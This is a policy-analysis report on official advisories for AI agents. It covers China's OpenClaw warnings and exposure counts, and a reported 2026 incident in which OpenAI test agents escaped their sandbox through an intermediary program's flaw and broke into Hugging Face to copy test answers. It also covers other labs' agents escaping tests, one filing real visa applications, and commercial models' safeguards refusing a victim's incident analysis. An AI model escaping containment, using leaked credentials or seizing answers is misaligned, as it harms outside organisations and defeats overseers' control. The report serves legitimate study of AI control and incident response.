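OpenClaw remained popular after the warning. In early March, nearly a thousand people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for engineers to install it for free, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). The ministry had asked users to secure their copies, not to avoid the software, so the queue doesn't prove that people ignored the advice. But people who need an engineer to install a program will probably struggle to review its network settings.

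Four more public warnings followed within two weeks in March.

| Date in 2026 | Issued by | Main request | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February | NVDB | Close unnecessary internet access; check permissions and passwords | Advice |
| 10 March | National computer emergency team | Tighten network controls; vet add-ons; install security updates | Advice |
| 11 March | NVDB | Follow six dos and six don'ts | Advice |
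| Reported 11 March | State bodies, state-owned companies and banks, to their staff | Do not install, or ask first | Orders in some workplaces, advice in others |
| 13 March | Public security ministry's information security centre | Update; keep copies off the public internet; limit what the agent may do | Advice |
| 22 March | Emergency team and an industry association | Users: run it on a separate device. Cloud companies: assess and strengthen their servers | Advice |

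In March, the emergency team used stronger language than the NVDB had in February, calling OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). It still advised precautions rather than removal.

The NVDB's list of dos and don'ts, printed in full in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), was the most detailed early warning. The NVDB advised users to run the latest official version, keep the agent off the internet, grant it as few permissions as possible and have a person confirm important actions such as deleting files. In some passages it told organisations to "prohibit" particular uses, but the ministry labelled the whole document as suggestions and attached no deadline or penalty, which avoided the confusion of India's 2024 advisory.

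The list's advice to read an add-on's code before installing it was clear, but few people outside software development could follow it. Some users were paying strangers to install OpenClaw for them.

Accounts of the workplace notices differ. Bloomberg's report, carried in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), says some employees were banned from using OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones connected to the company's network. One source told Bloomberg that a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use. One Reuters source said regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to deploy the software. The other, from a government agency, said the agency had warned staff and advised them against installing it but had not banned it. Tom's Hardware used "bans" in the headline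 of *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* but "warned" in the article.

All these sources were anonymous, and the ministries did not answer reporters' questions. The most likely explanation is that different employers issued different rules. Some employees were therefore under a real order, but nobody outside the government knows how many.

Universities' responses also varied. NTD's *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* (2026) cites university notices and reports that Nanjing Institute of Technology and others ordered staff and students to uninstall the software. NTD is hostile to the Chinese government. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences circulated a checklist for finding and securing exposed copies, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*. As the Boston hospitals did with power morcellators, institutions wrote differing rules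 where the national warnings had none.

### Subsidies for the same software

On 7 March, three days before the emergency team's alert, Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan to promote OpenClaw. Five other districts followed within a week, offering up to 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) per recipient, according to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026).

The Longgang District government's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, proposed subsidies for platforms that install OpenClaw free of charge. It would cover up to 40% of what a company spent on an OpenClaw system, capped at 2 million yuan a year. It would also offer up to 2 million yuan for contributions such as important code or new add-ons. Four days later, the NVDB told users to be careful with the add-on marketplace.

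Other public bodies were promoting the software. Another Shenzhen district, Futian, had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants. On 11 March, the day the NVDB published its list, the National Supercomputing Internet platform offered each user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that models process, for use with OpenClaw (Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026)).

These policies do not strictly contradict the warnings, since a company can take a subsidy and still configure the software carefully. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* suggests that the central government was tacitly allowing local experiments while staying cautious about security. This may be a sensible way to learn about a new technology, provided the experiments are small and someone is checking them.

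But a manager who hears that one part of the government will pay for OpenClaw may reasonably conclude that the danger another part describes isn't very serious. The FAA weakened its fuel-switch bulletin in a similar way by stating that the fault was not an unsafe condition. Following the advice on OpenClaw also took work and earned nothing, while a successful project could bring in millions of yuan. Districts could have removed much of the conflict by paying only for installations that followed the NVDB's list.

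Nobody seems to have measured whether the subsidies made the warnings less effective. Most of the subsidies were still drafts in March, and Longgang was taking comments on its draft until 6 April, so the money can't explain the rush to install OpenClaw in February and early March. Publicity about the subsidies may have added to it.

### Counting exposed copies

All the public warnings dealt with security settings, and several told users to keep OpenClaw off the public internet. Security companies can detect exposed copies from outside by scanning for ones that respond.

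*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compared two such scans. The company SecurityScorecard had counted 135,000 exposed copies in February, and a search on 31 March using the scanning company Censys found 63,070. CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% and attributed the drop to public scrutiny, repeated warnings and changes by some operators.

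The fall may be real, but two companies' scanners won't necessarily find the same machines. Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported just over 21,000 exposed machines on 31 January, five days before the first Chinese warning. Between that count and Censys's later one, exposure roughly tripled. Both trends could be true if exposure rose sharply in February and then partly fell back, but other counts from March make even this uncertain.

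| Date in 2026 | Who counted or reported it | Exposed copies worldwide | Where they were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Censys | More than 21,000 | Most in the US, then China |
| February | SecurityScorecard | More than 40,000, later 135,000 | Mostly China in the first count |
| 13 March | Public security ministry's centre | More than 200,000 | About 23,000 in China |
| Late March | Checks cited in *ASTELD* | About 500,000 | – |
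| 31 March | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | 63,070 | About half on three Chinese clouds |

The two late-March figures differ by a factor of eight, far more than a warning could plausibly explain. The figures for China are also inconsistent. On 13 March the ministry's centre placed about 12% of exposed copies in China. Eighteen days later, Censys found about 31,400 copies, half of its worldwide total, on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu alone. Some of those servers may be outside China, but the centre and Censys must also have counted different things.

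A count of exposed copies would be an incomplete measure of the risk even if everyone agreed on it. Scans no longer detect a copy once its user closes the gateway to outsiders, but the agent may still be running with a malicious add-on and access to everything on the machine.

Scans also provide very little evidence about the workplace orders, because office computers usually sit behind a company's firewall. That makes it hard to compare employees under orders with people who had only received advice, which would be the closest equivalent here to Bitsight's comparison of federal agencies with everyone else. Several employers told staff to report existing installations, so the data may exist, but nobody has published it.

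A better estimate of the public warnings' effect would use the same scanner every week and compare copies on Chinese clouds with copies elsewhere, before and after 10 March. It would still be imperfect, because users in other countries were reading warnings from security companies at the same time.

### Removals, updates and cloud installers

Some people did remove the software. The Online Citizen reports that after the March warnings, Business Insider found many sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese resale site, offering to uninstall it for about 299 yuan ($44). The listings suggest some demand, but they don't show how many people paid, or whether those people were worried by the warnings or had just lost interest in the agent.

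The maintainers made OpenClaw safer in several ways, but there is little sign that they did so because of the Chinese warnings. They had released version 2026.1.29 before the first warning, and *ASTELD* reports that they began scanning add-ons after malicious ones were discovered. On 23 April they patched four more flaws that the security company Cyera had found. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* later reported that 65,000 to 180,000 servers were exposed to the internet, but did not establish how many had installed the patch.

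Users had a good reason to put off updates. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* describes a large rewrite of the program that stopped many existing add-ons from working. Advice to run the latest version is harder to follow when updating may stop the agent from doing the tasks people installed it for.

The cloud companies were in the best position to act on a large scale. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* reports more than 17,500 vulnerable copies, 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting companies' servers. A company that offers one-click installation chooses its customers' initial settings, so it could close the gateway by default. It could also warn existing customers directly.

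The March warnings did not hold these companies back commercially. Tencent launched a range of OpenClaw products on 10 March, the day of the emergency team's alert, and its chief executive promoted them the next morning. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* has instructions for customers on protecting their copies. The most important change would have been to the one-click installers, but it is not known whether any of the companies changed theirs because of a warning.

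Moving the agent to a rented server keeps it away from the files on a personal computer, in line with the official advice to use a separate device, but strangers can reach the server if its settings are wrong.

### Warnings in other countries

Other governments mostly gave similar advice. Western Australia's cybersecurity centre (WASOC) told administrators to install the January fix in *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026). Thailand's cybersecurity centre (ThaiCERT) passed on the Chinese alert six days after it came out, in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement on the risks to personal data. Australia's national cybersecurity centre and its foreign partners later issued joint guidance on AI agents in general.

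CSA Singapore published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) on 28 May, almost four months after China's first warning, and gave fuller instructions. It advised individuals not to install the open-source version on devices that hold sensitive data, and organisations not to use that version in critical systems. It also told organisations to test whether their safety controls worked before relying on them. Singapore's advisory left less doubt about official policy than China's warnings did, because it covered the benefits and the risks in the same document.

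### Nobody to order a recall from

In July 2026 the NVDB issued a warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alleging that some versions could send users' locations and identifying details to the company without consent. According to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the NVDB told users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the suspect code. Users still had to act, but Anthropic alone controlled the product and could issue a corrected version for everyone.

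OpenClaw has no owner comparable to Peloton. The CPSC could press Peloton for a recall because the company had sold the treadmills, had money for refunds and knew who most of its customers were. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and moved OpenClaw to an open-source foundation, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). *ASTELD* notes that it had no security response team. A foundation that gives software away has none of Peloton's advantages, and if a government persuaded it to delete the code, every existing copy would keep running.

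There are also many versions that the maintainers do not control, including those released by Tencent and MiniMax. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested one called QClaw, a name Tencent uses for one of its products, and 113 of 205 attempted attacks succeeded. The attempts ranged from gathering information to stealing passwords, so the 55% success rate is not the chance that an attacker would take over the machine. But it shows that an alert naming only OpenClaw could leave out people who face much the same danger. Singapore's advisory dealt with this by naming two variants and telling organisations to check for themselves whether such products were secure enough.

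With no owner to deal with, a government has to work through everyone who controls part of the system. The marketplace can remove a malicious add-on, but copies already installed will remain. Employers can keep the agent off their computers. If the developers of the underlying models could recognise unsafe copies of the agent, they could refuse requests from them, but users could then switch to another model, including an open-weight one that nobody can cut off.

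Hosting companies are the simplest targets for regulating copies on rented servers. Three Chinese companies hosted about half of the exposed copies that Censys found at the end of March. An order requiring them to provide safe default settings and disconnect dangerously exposed copies would have reached more than 30,000 machines without relying on each user to read a warning. The March guidelines asked cloud companies to do this kind of work but did not require it.

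## AI agents that broke into outside systems: the advisories of 2026

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. Eleven weeks later, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent came from a test at OpenAI, and nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face.

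OpenAI was running these agents itself and could stop them, whereas nobody can switch off every copy of OpenClaw. Because of this, and because no criminal took part, the incident is the closest test so far of what official advice can do about a model's own dangerous behaviour.

### Advice for organisations that adopt agents

In its notice about the May guidance, CISA (2026) warned of "emergent behaviors", roughly meaning things an agent does that nobody designed it to do. It also warned that agents could gain too much access and that it might be unclear who was accountable for them. The agencies advised organisations to limit agents' autonomy and not to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommended layered defences, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments.

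This advice could have done little to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. The agencies wrote it for organisations that adopt agents, whereas OpenAI was testing its own. OpenAI had also already limited what its agents could reach, but they got around the limits.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. To find the upper limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

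The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software only through an intermediary program, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it. They used the flaw to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to copy them.

The agents also used publicly exposed passwords or keys to log in to four accounts on four other services. They used two of these accounts in the operation and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI's review found that agents had logged in to a few more accounts this way in other tests, but it found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

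Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, reported in its advisory *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* that neither company found signs that the agents had tampered with Hugging Face's public models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by the agents.

OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about what its models would do for an ordinary customer, but much stronger evidence about whether a leading developer can contain a capable model during a test. Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from the company itself, although it asked outside organisations to check its findings.

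### From the intrusion to the advisories

Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team independently noticed the unusual activity, but by the time the two companies' teams were in contact, Hugging Face had already stopped the agents on its own systems and begun to investigate.

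| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from OpenAI's statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 May | Six agencies publish guidance on adopting agents | 81 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 before |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | – |
| 28 July to 7 August | IMDA publishes its advisory | 7 to 17 after |
| 16 October | Three US agencies publish ten voluntary practices | 87 after |
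| 30 November | CISA publishes an alert about criminals' AI attack tools | 132 after |

IMDA's advisory has no publication date. The date at the top, 21 July, is that of OpenAI's statement, but the advisory includes details that OpenAI added on 28 July. It was online by 7 August.

The gap between 7 to 17 days and 87 days overstates how slow the US agencies were, because they were writing a different kind of document. IMDA summarised one incident and listed precautions. The US agencies wrote general practices for a new type of incident, and NIST, the US standards institute, had held a workshop on the subject in May. Still, the longer project would not have prevented them from publishing a short alert in July.

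One reason an agency might not issue a public alert is that only a few companies, such as OpenAI, train models this capable, so officials can telephone them. CISA needs a public list for faulty software because thousands of organisations run it. A public alert about an escaped agent would mostly have helped the organisations that the agent might break into next.

CISA's existing tools would have dealt with only part of the problem. OpenAI reported the flaw in the intermediary program to its maker. Once there is a fix, CISA can add such a flaw to the KEV catalog, its list of flaws that attackers have used. That would protect other owners of the program, but a patch does not change the model, which may well find another unknown flaw.

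### Other developers' disclosures

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that companies besides OpenAI, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites that summer. He links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and to an August NPR report about a Meta model that breached an outside firm during a security test.

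These incidents probably varied a lot in severity. Those OpenAI disclosed ranged from compromising an entire platform to reading the contents of a single account. The Anthropic model that filed real visa applications when it should have been filling in a practice form seems to have done so without breaking into anything.

According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes over the summer. This is a guess about events that monitoring may have missed, so it is a poor estimate of how many happened, but it suggests that the researchers do not trust their companies' monitoring to catch such escapes.

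Chris Painter, president of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, told Congress in October that developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents during tests, because agents produce too much data for people to read. Looking through the 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face incident alone would take one person 47 hours at ten seconds per action.

### Singapore's advice to developers and possible victims

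IMDA addressed organisations that run or test agents and organisations that host AI models or get them from platforms such as Hugging Face.

IMDA told those running agents to treat them as untrusted software. It advised them to isolate each agent, let it see as few files as possible and define which systems it may target. It also told them to secure everything the agent can reach from inside the test environment, since a weakness there can become a way out, and to keep a permanent record of every action an agent takes so that investigators can reconstruct events.

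To limit the damage from a break-in, IMDA advised platforms and their users to run untrusted code only under tight control and to divide their networks so that a stolen password gives access to only a small part. It also recommended setting alerts for thousands of short automated actions, which may indicate an AI agent.

Some of this advice would be hard to carry out. Replacing access credentials after every use, for example, is realistic only for an organisation that has automated the process. IMDA sensibly suggested that organisations assess their own risks before adopting any of the measures, but this leaves a small company with no obvious place to start.

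When Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. IMDA therefore advised having such a model ready before an incident, but only for organisations that run agents. The advice belonged at least as much in the list for platforms, because Hugging Face needed the model as the victim of the attack.

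IMDA also wanted commercial models to block large volumes of requests that contain attack commands. This might stop some attackers, but it would also cause more refusals like those that delayed Hugging Face. OpenAI responded to Hugging Face's problem by admitting it to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models. Hugging Face got this access only after the attack, and other organisations would need approval before they were attacked to have it in time.

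### What counts as a control incident

The US document came from CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISSI, NIST's AI testing and standards centre. It contains ten voluntary practices for managing what the agencies call "SI control incidents". SI is the government's term for AI.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's limits or controls. Those limits and controls include any policy or security measure meant to limit the task or keep people in charge.

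The agencies count implicit limits as well as explicit ones, which matters in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had told its models to hack, so a lawyer could argue that the intrusion followed instructions. But the isolated test environment already made clear where the agents were supposed to work, whether or not OpenAI had written down that Hugging Face was off limits.

An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. An agent would cause a control incident if it entered a forbidden part of its developer's own network or operated physical machinery without permission. However, if someone had secretly trained a model to misbehave on command, the agencies would treat its actions as instructed.

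The word "significant" is the weakest part of the definition. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list a scoring method as future work. They also say that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until there is a common scale, two companies could face the same incident and reach different conclusions about what to do.

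The NSA added to the uncertainty when it announced the practices on 20 October. The announcement described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). Taken literally, this description would exclude an escape that the developer stopped before it affected anything. It would also include an agent that obeys commands an attacker has hidden in a web page, although the practices document treats such an agent as instructed. Companies should presumably follow the practices document, but many people will read only the announcement.

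A control near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, a monitor might catch an agent preparing to exploit a flaw in its test environment and shut the agent down in time. Near-misses are valuable because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, and they are probably more common than full incidents. If a developer records none, it is hard to tell whether its controls are good or it isn't looking. The FAA had the same difficulty with reports of faulty fuel switches.

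### The ten practices

The agencies arranged the practices in five stages modelled on ordinary cybersecurity. The table compares them with what OpenAI had announced by 29 July, eleven weeks before the document came out.

| Stage | What the agencies ask for | What OpenAI had reported by 29 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Technical limits on agents; trained staff | An isolated test environment, which failed; stricter controls afterwards |
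| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checks that the monitoring works | Its security team noticed the activity; it planned stronger monitoring of internal tests |
| Respond | Evidence; a way to shut the activity down | A joint investigation with Hugging Face; it deactivated the prototype |
| Recover | Stronger containment before agents resume work | Controls that slowed its research while engineers fixed the flaws |
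| Report | Coordination with those affected; notice to government; public information | Work with Hugging Face; notices to other services; public updates |

Much of the preparation stage is ordinary security advice, such as giving agents access only to what they need and allowing connections only to approved addresses. The AI-specific advice includes limiting how agents communicate with each other, in case they coordinate without permission, and blocking ways an agent could copy a model's files elsewhere. The agencies also want companies to decide in advance which events should trigger an automatic shutdown.

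The most useful recommendation is probably to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes. OpenAI had already restricted network access to a single channel, which is close to what the agencies advise. The restriction failed because the models attacked the channel itself. A company that followed only the advice about restricting connections could fail the same way.

The agencies also ask for drills, independent auditors and a way for outsiders to report incidents. A victim that sees a strange agent on its network could then contact the developer quickly, if it can tell whose agent it is. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

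Johnson reads the document as a warning against relying on AI alone to monitor and restrain other AI, but the passage he quotes is about testing the controls. It recommends using both people and AI systems for the tests, and using AI only where it could not harm critical systems if it went out of bounds. A company could follow this advice without changing how it monitors AI, and monitoring by AI is the industry practice that Painter described.

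### Telling the government remains optional

The reporting stage of the guidance has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance makes none of them compulsory, although the White House task force had earlier said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

Notifying the government may be the practice that adds most to what OpenAI was already doing. In its July statement and updates, OpenAI described working with Hugging Face and outside advisers, and informing the maker of the faulty software and the owners of other services. It did not mention notifying any government agency about the incident, though it may have done so privately.

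Early notice to the authorities would let an agency compare several escapes, see what they have in common, and warn others without naming the companies. If each developer instead decides what to publish on its blog and when, nobody outside the companies can tell whether ten incidents share a cause.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the July intrusion shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. Arnold, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, goes further in a statement the institute published, calling voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use their models internally.

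Voluntary disclosure worked reasonably well in July. OpenAI published an account of the intrusion five days after Hugging Face did, then added further cases as its review went on. But the intrusion was already public, and an investigation could have traced the agents back to OpenAI. An incident that the victim never notices would be a better test of voluntary disclosure, because the public would hear about it only if the developer chose to report it.

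A pending US rule would make reporting cyber incidents mandatory, but it may not close this gap. It would require organisations in critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, but the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The rule mainly covers organisations that suffer attacks, so a power company would have to report that an agent had broken in, but the agent's developer might have no such duty.

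### Who could act on each document

The US and Singapore documents overlap in their advice to developers and differ in what they offer everyone else.

| Reader | Singapore's advisory | US practices of October | What this reader can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer testing its own agents | Isolate agents, secure nearby systems, record every action | All ten practices | Stop the agent, improve containment, retrain the model |
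| Organisation using someone else's agent | The same advice as for developers | The practices "may also apply" | Limit the agent's access or stop using it |
| Platform or company that an agent might attack | A separate list of defences | No advice of its own; developers should coordinate with it | Make a break-in harder and detect it sooner |

The US agencies put the developer first, which makes sense because the developer can remove the danger at its source. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the agencies were thinking especially of models not yet on the market and models with reduced safeguards. The prototype at OpenAI fits both descriptions.

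The NSA again described the document more broadly, and "strongly" encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. It singled out those who protect the defence department's networks and military contractors. A hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule appointments would struggle to adopt all the practices. It can restrict the agent's access and monitor what it does, but it can't retrain the model, and it has little use for advice on running hazardous tests.

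IMDA wrote for Singapore's information, communications and media sector, where many more companies use AI platforms than test the most capable models. The half of its advisory that lists defences was therefore probably more useful to most readers than the half about testing, which was most relevant to a few developers, most of them in other countries.

### What changed at the developers

OpenAI announced its main changes on 21 July, at least a week before IMDA's advisory and 87 days before the US practices, so neither document can have prompted them. OpenClaw's maintainers also fixed a critical flaw before the first Chinese warning. In both cases, those who could fix the product learned of the danger before the authorities published anything.

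OpenAI said the stricter controls were slowing its research, which makes them more credible than a general promise to do better. But it described them as lasting until the flaws were fixed, so they may since have ended. OpenAI also said it would strengthen its protections for future tests and training, without giving details that an outsider could check.

Critics cited by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established security firms. This criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved but also brought in CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, early in the investigation. A security firm can trace how an intruder moved through a network, while an AI research group is better placed to study why a model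 went looking for the answers.

Some of the incidents that companies disclosed later may have happened before the events of July and come to light only when the companies checked their records after OpenAI's announcement, so the disclosures do not show that the companies failed to learn from those events. But Anthropic's agent filed the visa applications between May and August, so that problem, at least, seems to have continued for some time after the Hugging Face intrusion became public.

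It is too early to see any effect of the October practices, and a count of reported incidents could mislead. Suppose agents escape 1,000 times in a year and developers notice and report 10% of the escapes, which makes 100 reports. If better controls then cut the number of escapes to 500 and better monitoring raises the share reported to 40%, the number of reports will double to 200 even though there were half as many escapes.

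A more reliable sign of improvement would be how long agents stay active outside their limits before someone notices, and whether the developer or the victim notices first. Developers could publish both without revealing how an agent escaped. They might reasonably ask for a common definition of severity before agreeing to be compared, but the agencies have not yet written one.

### Help for the victims

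Parnes (2026) argues in the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This is a little harsh, since the agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to give them a way to report incidents. But both practices depend on the developer's cooperation. The document is not written for a company that finds an unknown agent in its network and has to decide what to do in the next hour.

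CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), shows that an agency can write useful advice for such a company. It warns about criminals and other hackers who use AI agents to automate their attacks. CISA had responded to numerous cases at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It named five of the tools, including ARTEX and Cairn, and told organisations what to do immediately.

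CISA explained that the tools let attackers target more organisations at greater speed, using the same methods against the same flaws as before. Most of its advice was therefore familiar. It recommended installing security updates, removing systems from the public internet, limiting permissions and dividing networks. For guidance on which updates to install first, it referred readers to its June directive, which is binding on federal agencies and advisory for others.

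Preparation matters more than usual against such tools. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which less than three hours passed between the choice of a target and privileged access to its cloud systems. Even CISA's shortest deadline for an update is three days, so an organisation that waits for signs of an attack will be too late.

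The alert was late for some victims as well. Microsoft had published a warning about ARTEX on 6 November, and the FBI had followed about a week later. By the end of the month, firms that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. These firms sell recovery services, and not every breach involved AI, but many government departments had also disclosed breaches in the preceding weeks. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the AI tools had affected.

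This is an ordinary cyber alert, in which an attacker intends the harm and readers can protect their own systems without waiting for anyone else. An escaped agent is different because its developer can stop it and will usually want to. CISA can therefore ask the developer, unlike a criminal, to monitor its agents more carefully.

But the two can look much the same from inside the victim's network. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible before the public knew whose it was. Nearly everything on CISA's November list would also help against an agent that had escaped from a test, and the list overlaps a lot with IMDA's advice to platforms. US agencies could therefore have issued a similar alert in July without settling any of the harder questions about AI, such as how to define a control incident.

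### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission may go beyond advice and formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open the investigations as soon as that month. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

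The Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's statement. Under the EU's AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The prospect of losing a market seems to have led X to restrict Grok, so these powers could influence OpenAI and Anthropic well before the Commission imposes a fine. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok has already lasted more than ten months, so a decision could take a long time.

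The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies. Some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web, that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's prototype, which the company never meant to release and has since deactivated. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same intrusion and was not just a research prototype. If the lawyers are right about both models, the Commission would have the least power over a model at the stage when developers deliberately remove its safeguards.

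## What an alert system for dangerous model behaviour would need

CISA can list a software flaw within a day of learning that attackers are using it, partly because software companies already have standard ways to report, number and fix flaws. Dangerous behaviour by an AI model does not fit these arrangements well. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing disconnect between AI security and established practice for disclosing software flaws. An alert system for models would need a way to receive reports, a test that reproduces the behaviour, a threshold for publishing, a stable name for the behaviour, a remedy, a recipient who can apply it, and a date for checking the result.

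An invented example shows what each part involves. Suppose that in one session in 10,000, a popular chatbot encourages someone to stop taking psychiatric medication without asking a doctor. People hold 50 million sessions with it a day, so it gives this advice 5,000 times a day. Most users would ignore it, but if one in 1,000 followed it and came to serious harm, that would be five people a day.

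The developer hosts the chatbot and sells access to the model to other companies, including one that runs a mental health app. The developer has also published an earlier version as an open-weight model.

### Getting reports to someone who can act

Each witness would see only one conversation. A user might be pleased with the advice, so the first report could come from a relative, a doctor or a researcher, and it's not obvious where they should send it. Slides from a workshop that NIST held in May 2026 list about 23 organisations involved in AI incident reporting, about five that run vulnerability databases and six that track breaches. If five doctors each reported to a different organisation, each organisation would have only one report and none would see the pattern.

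Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it concerns. They also want developers to accept reports about more than security and to promise not to punish researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, so a researcher who reports a fault may lose their account.

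Another set of slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notices to a government body. An alert system needs both. Developers may be more willing to discuss a suspicion with each other than to report it to a regulator, but an agency can't warn anyone about a problem it doesn't know about.

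In this example, the most useful report would include the conversation, the date and the name of the product, but people may not want to send a government agency a conversation about their mental health. With the user's permission, the developer could use a session number to find the conversation in its own records, so the agency would not need to hold a copy.

### Reproducing behaviour that appears only sometimes

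Ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same input, but a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer 50 times and a dangerous one the next time. If the dangerous behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fault appears in one session in 10,000, a tester who runs 100 ordinary sessions has a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. A developer who tries the reporter's question 20 times and sees nothing wrong has almost no evidence that the fault is absent.

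Testers can run a much smaller test if they find out what triggers the behaviour. Suppose it occurs only in long conversations in which the user has already complained about side effects. These make up one session in 1,000, and the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in one in ten of them. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but a test that uses only these conversations can be about 1,000 times smaller.

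| Sessions tested | Rate of the behaviour | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Sessions without a failure needed to show a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sessions | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 300,000 |
| Long conversations with complaints about side effects | 1 in 10 | 29 | 299 |

The last column is based on 95% confidence. The smaller test covers only the known trigger, so the chatbot might still give the same advice in other conversations.

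The developer also has to keep the version of the model that produced the original reply. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) reports that a panel at a 2021 forum told the agency that products which change with use are hard to evaluate after an incident. Hosted chatbots add to this problem because their developers can replace the model overnight, so a tester who gets a safe answer a week later may be testing a different one.

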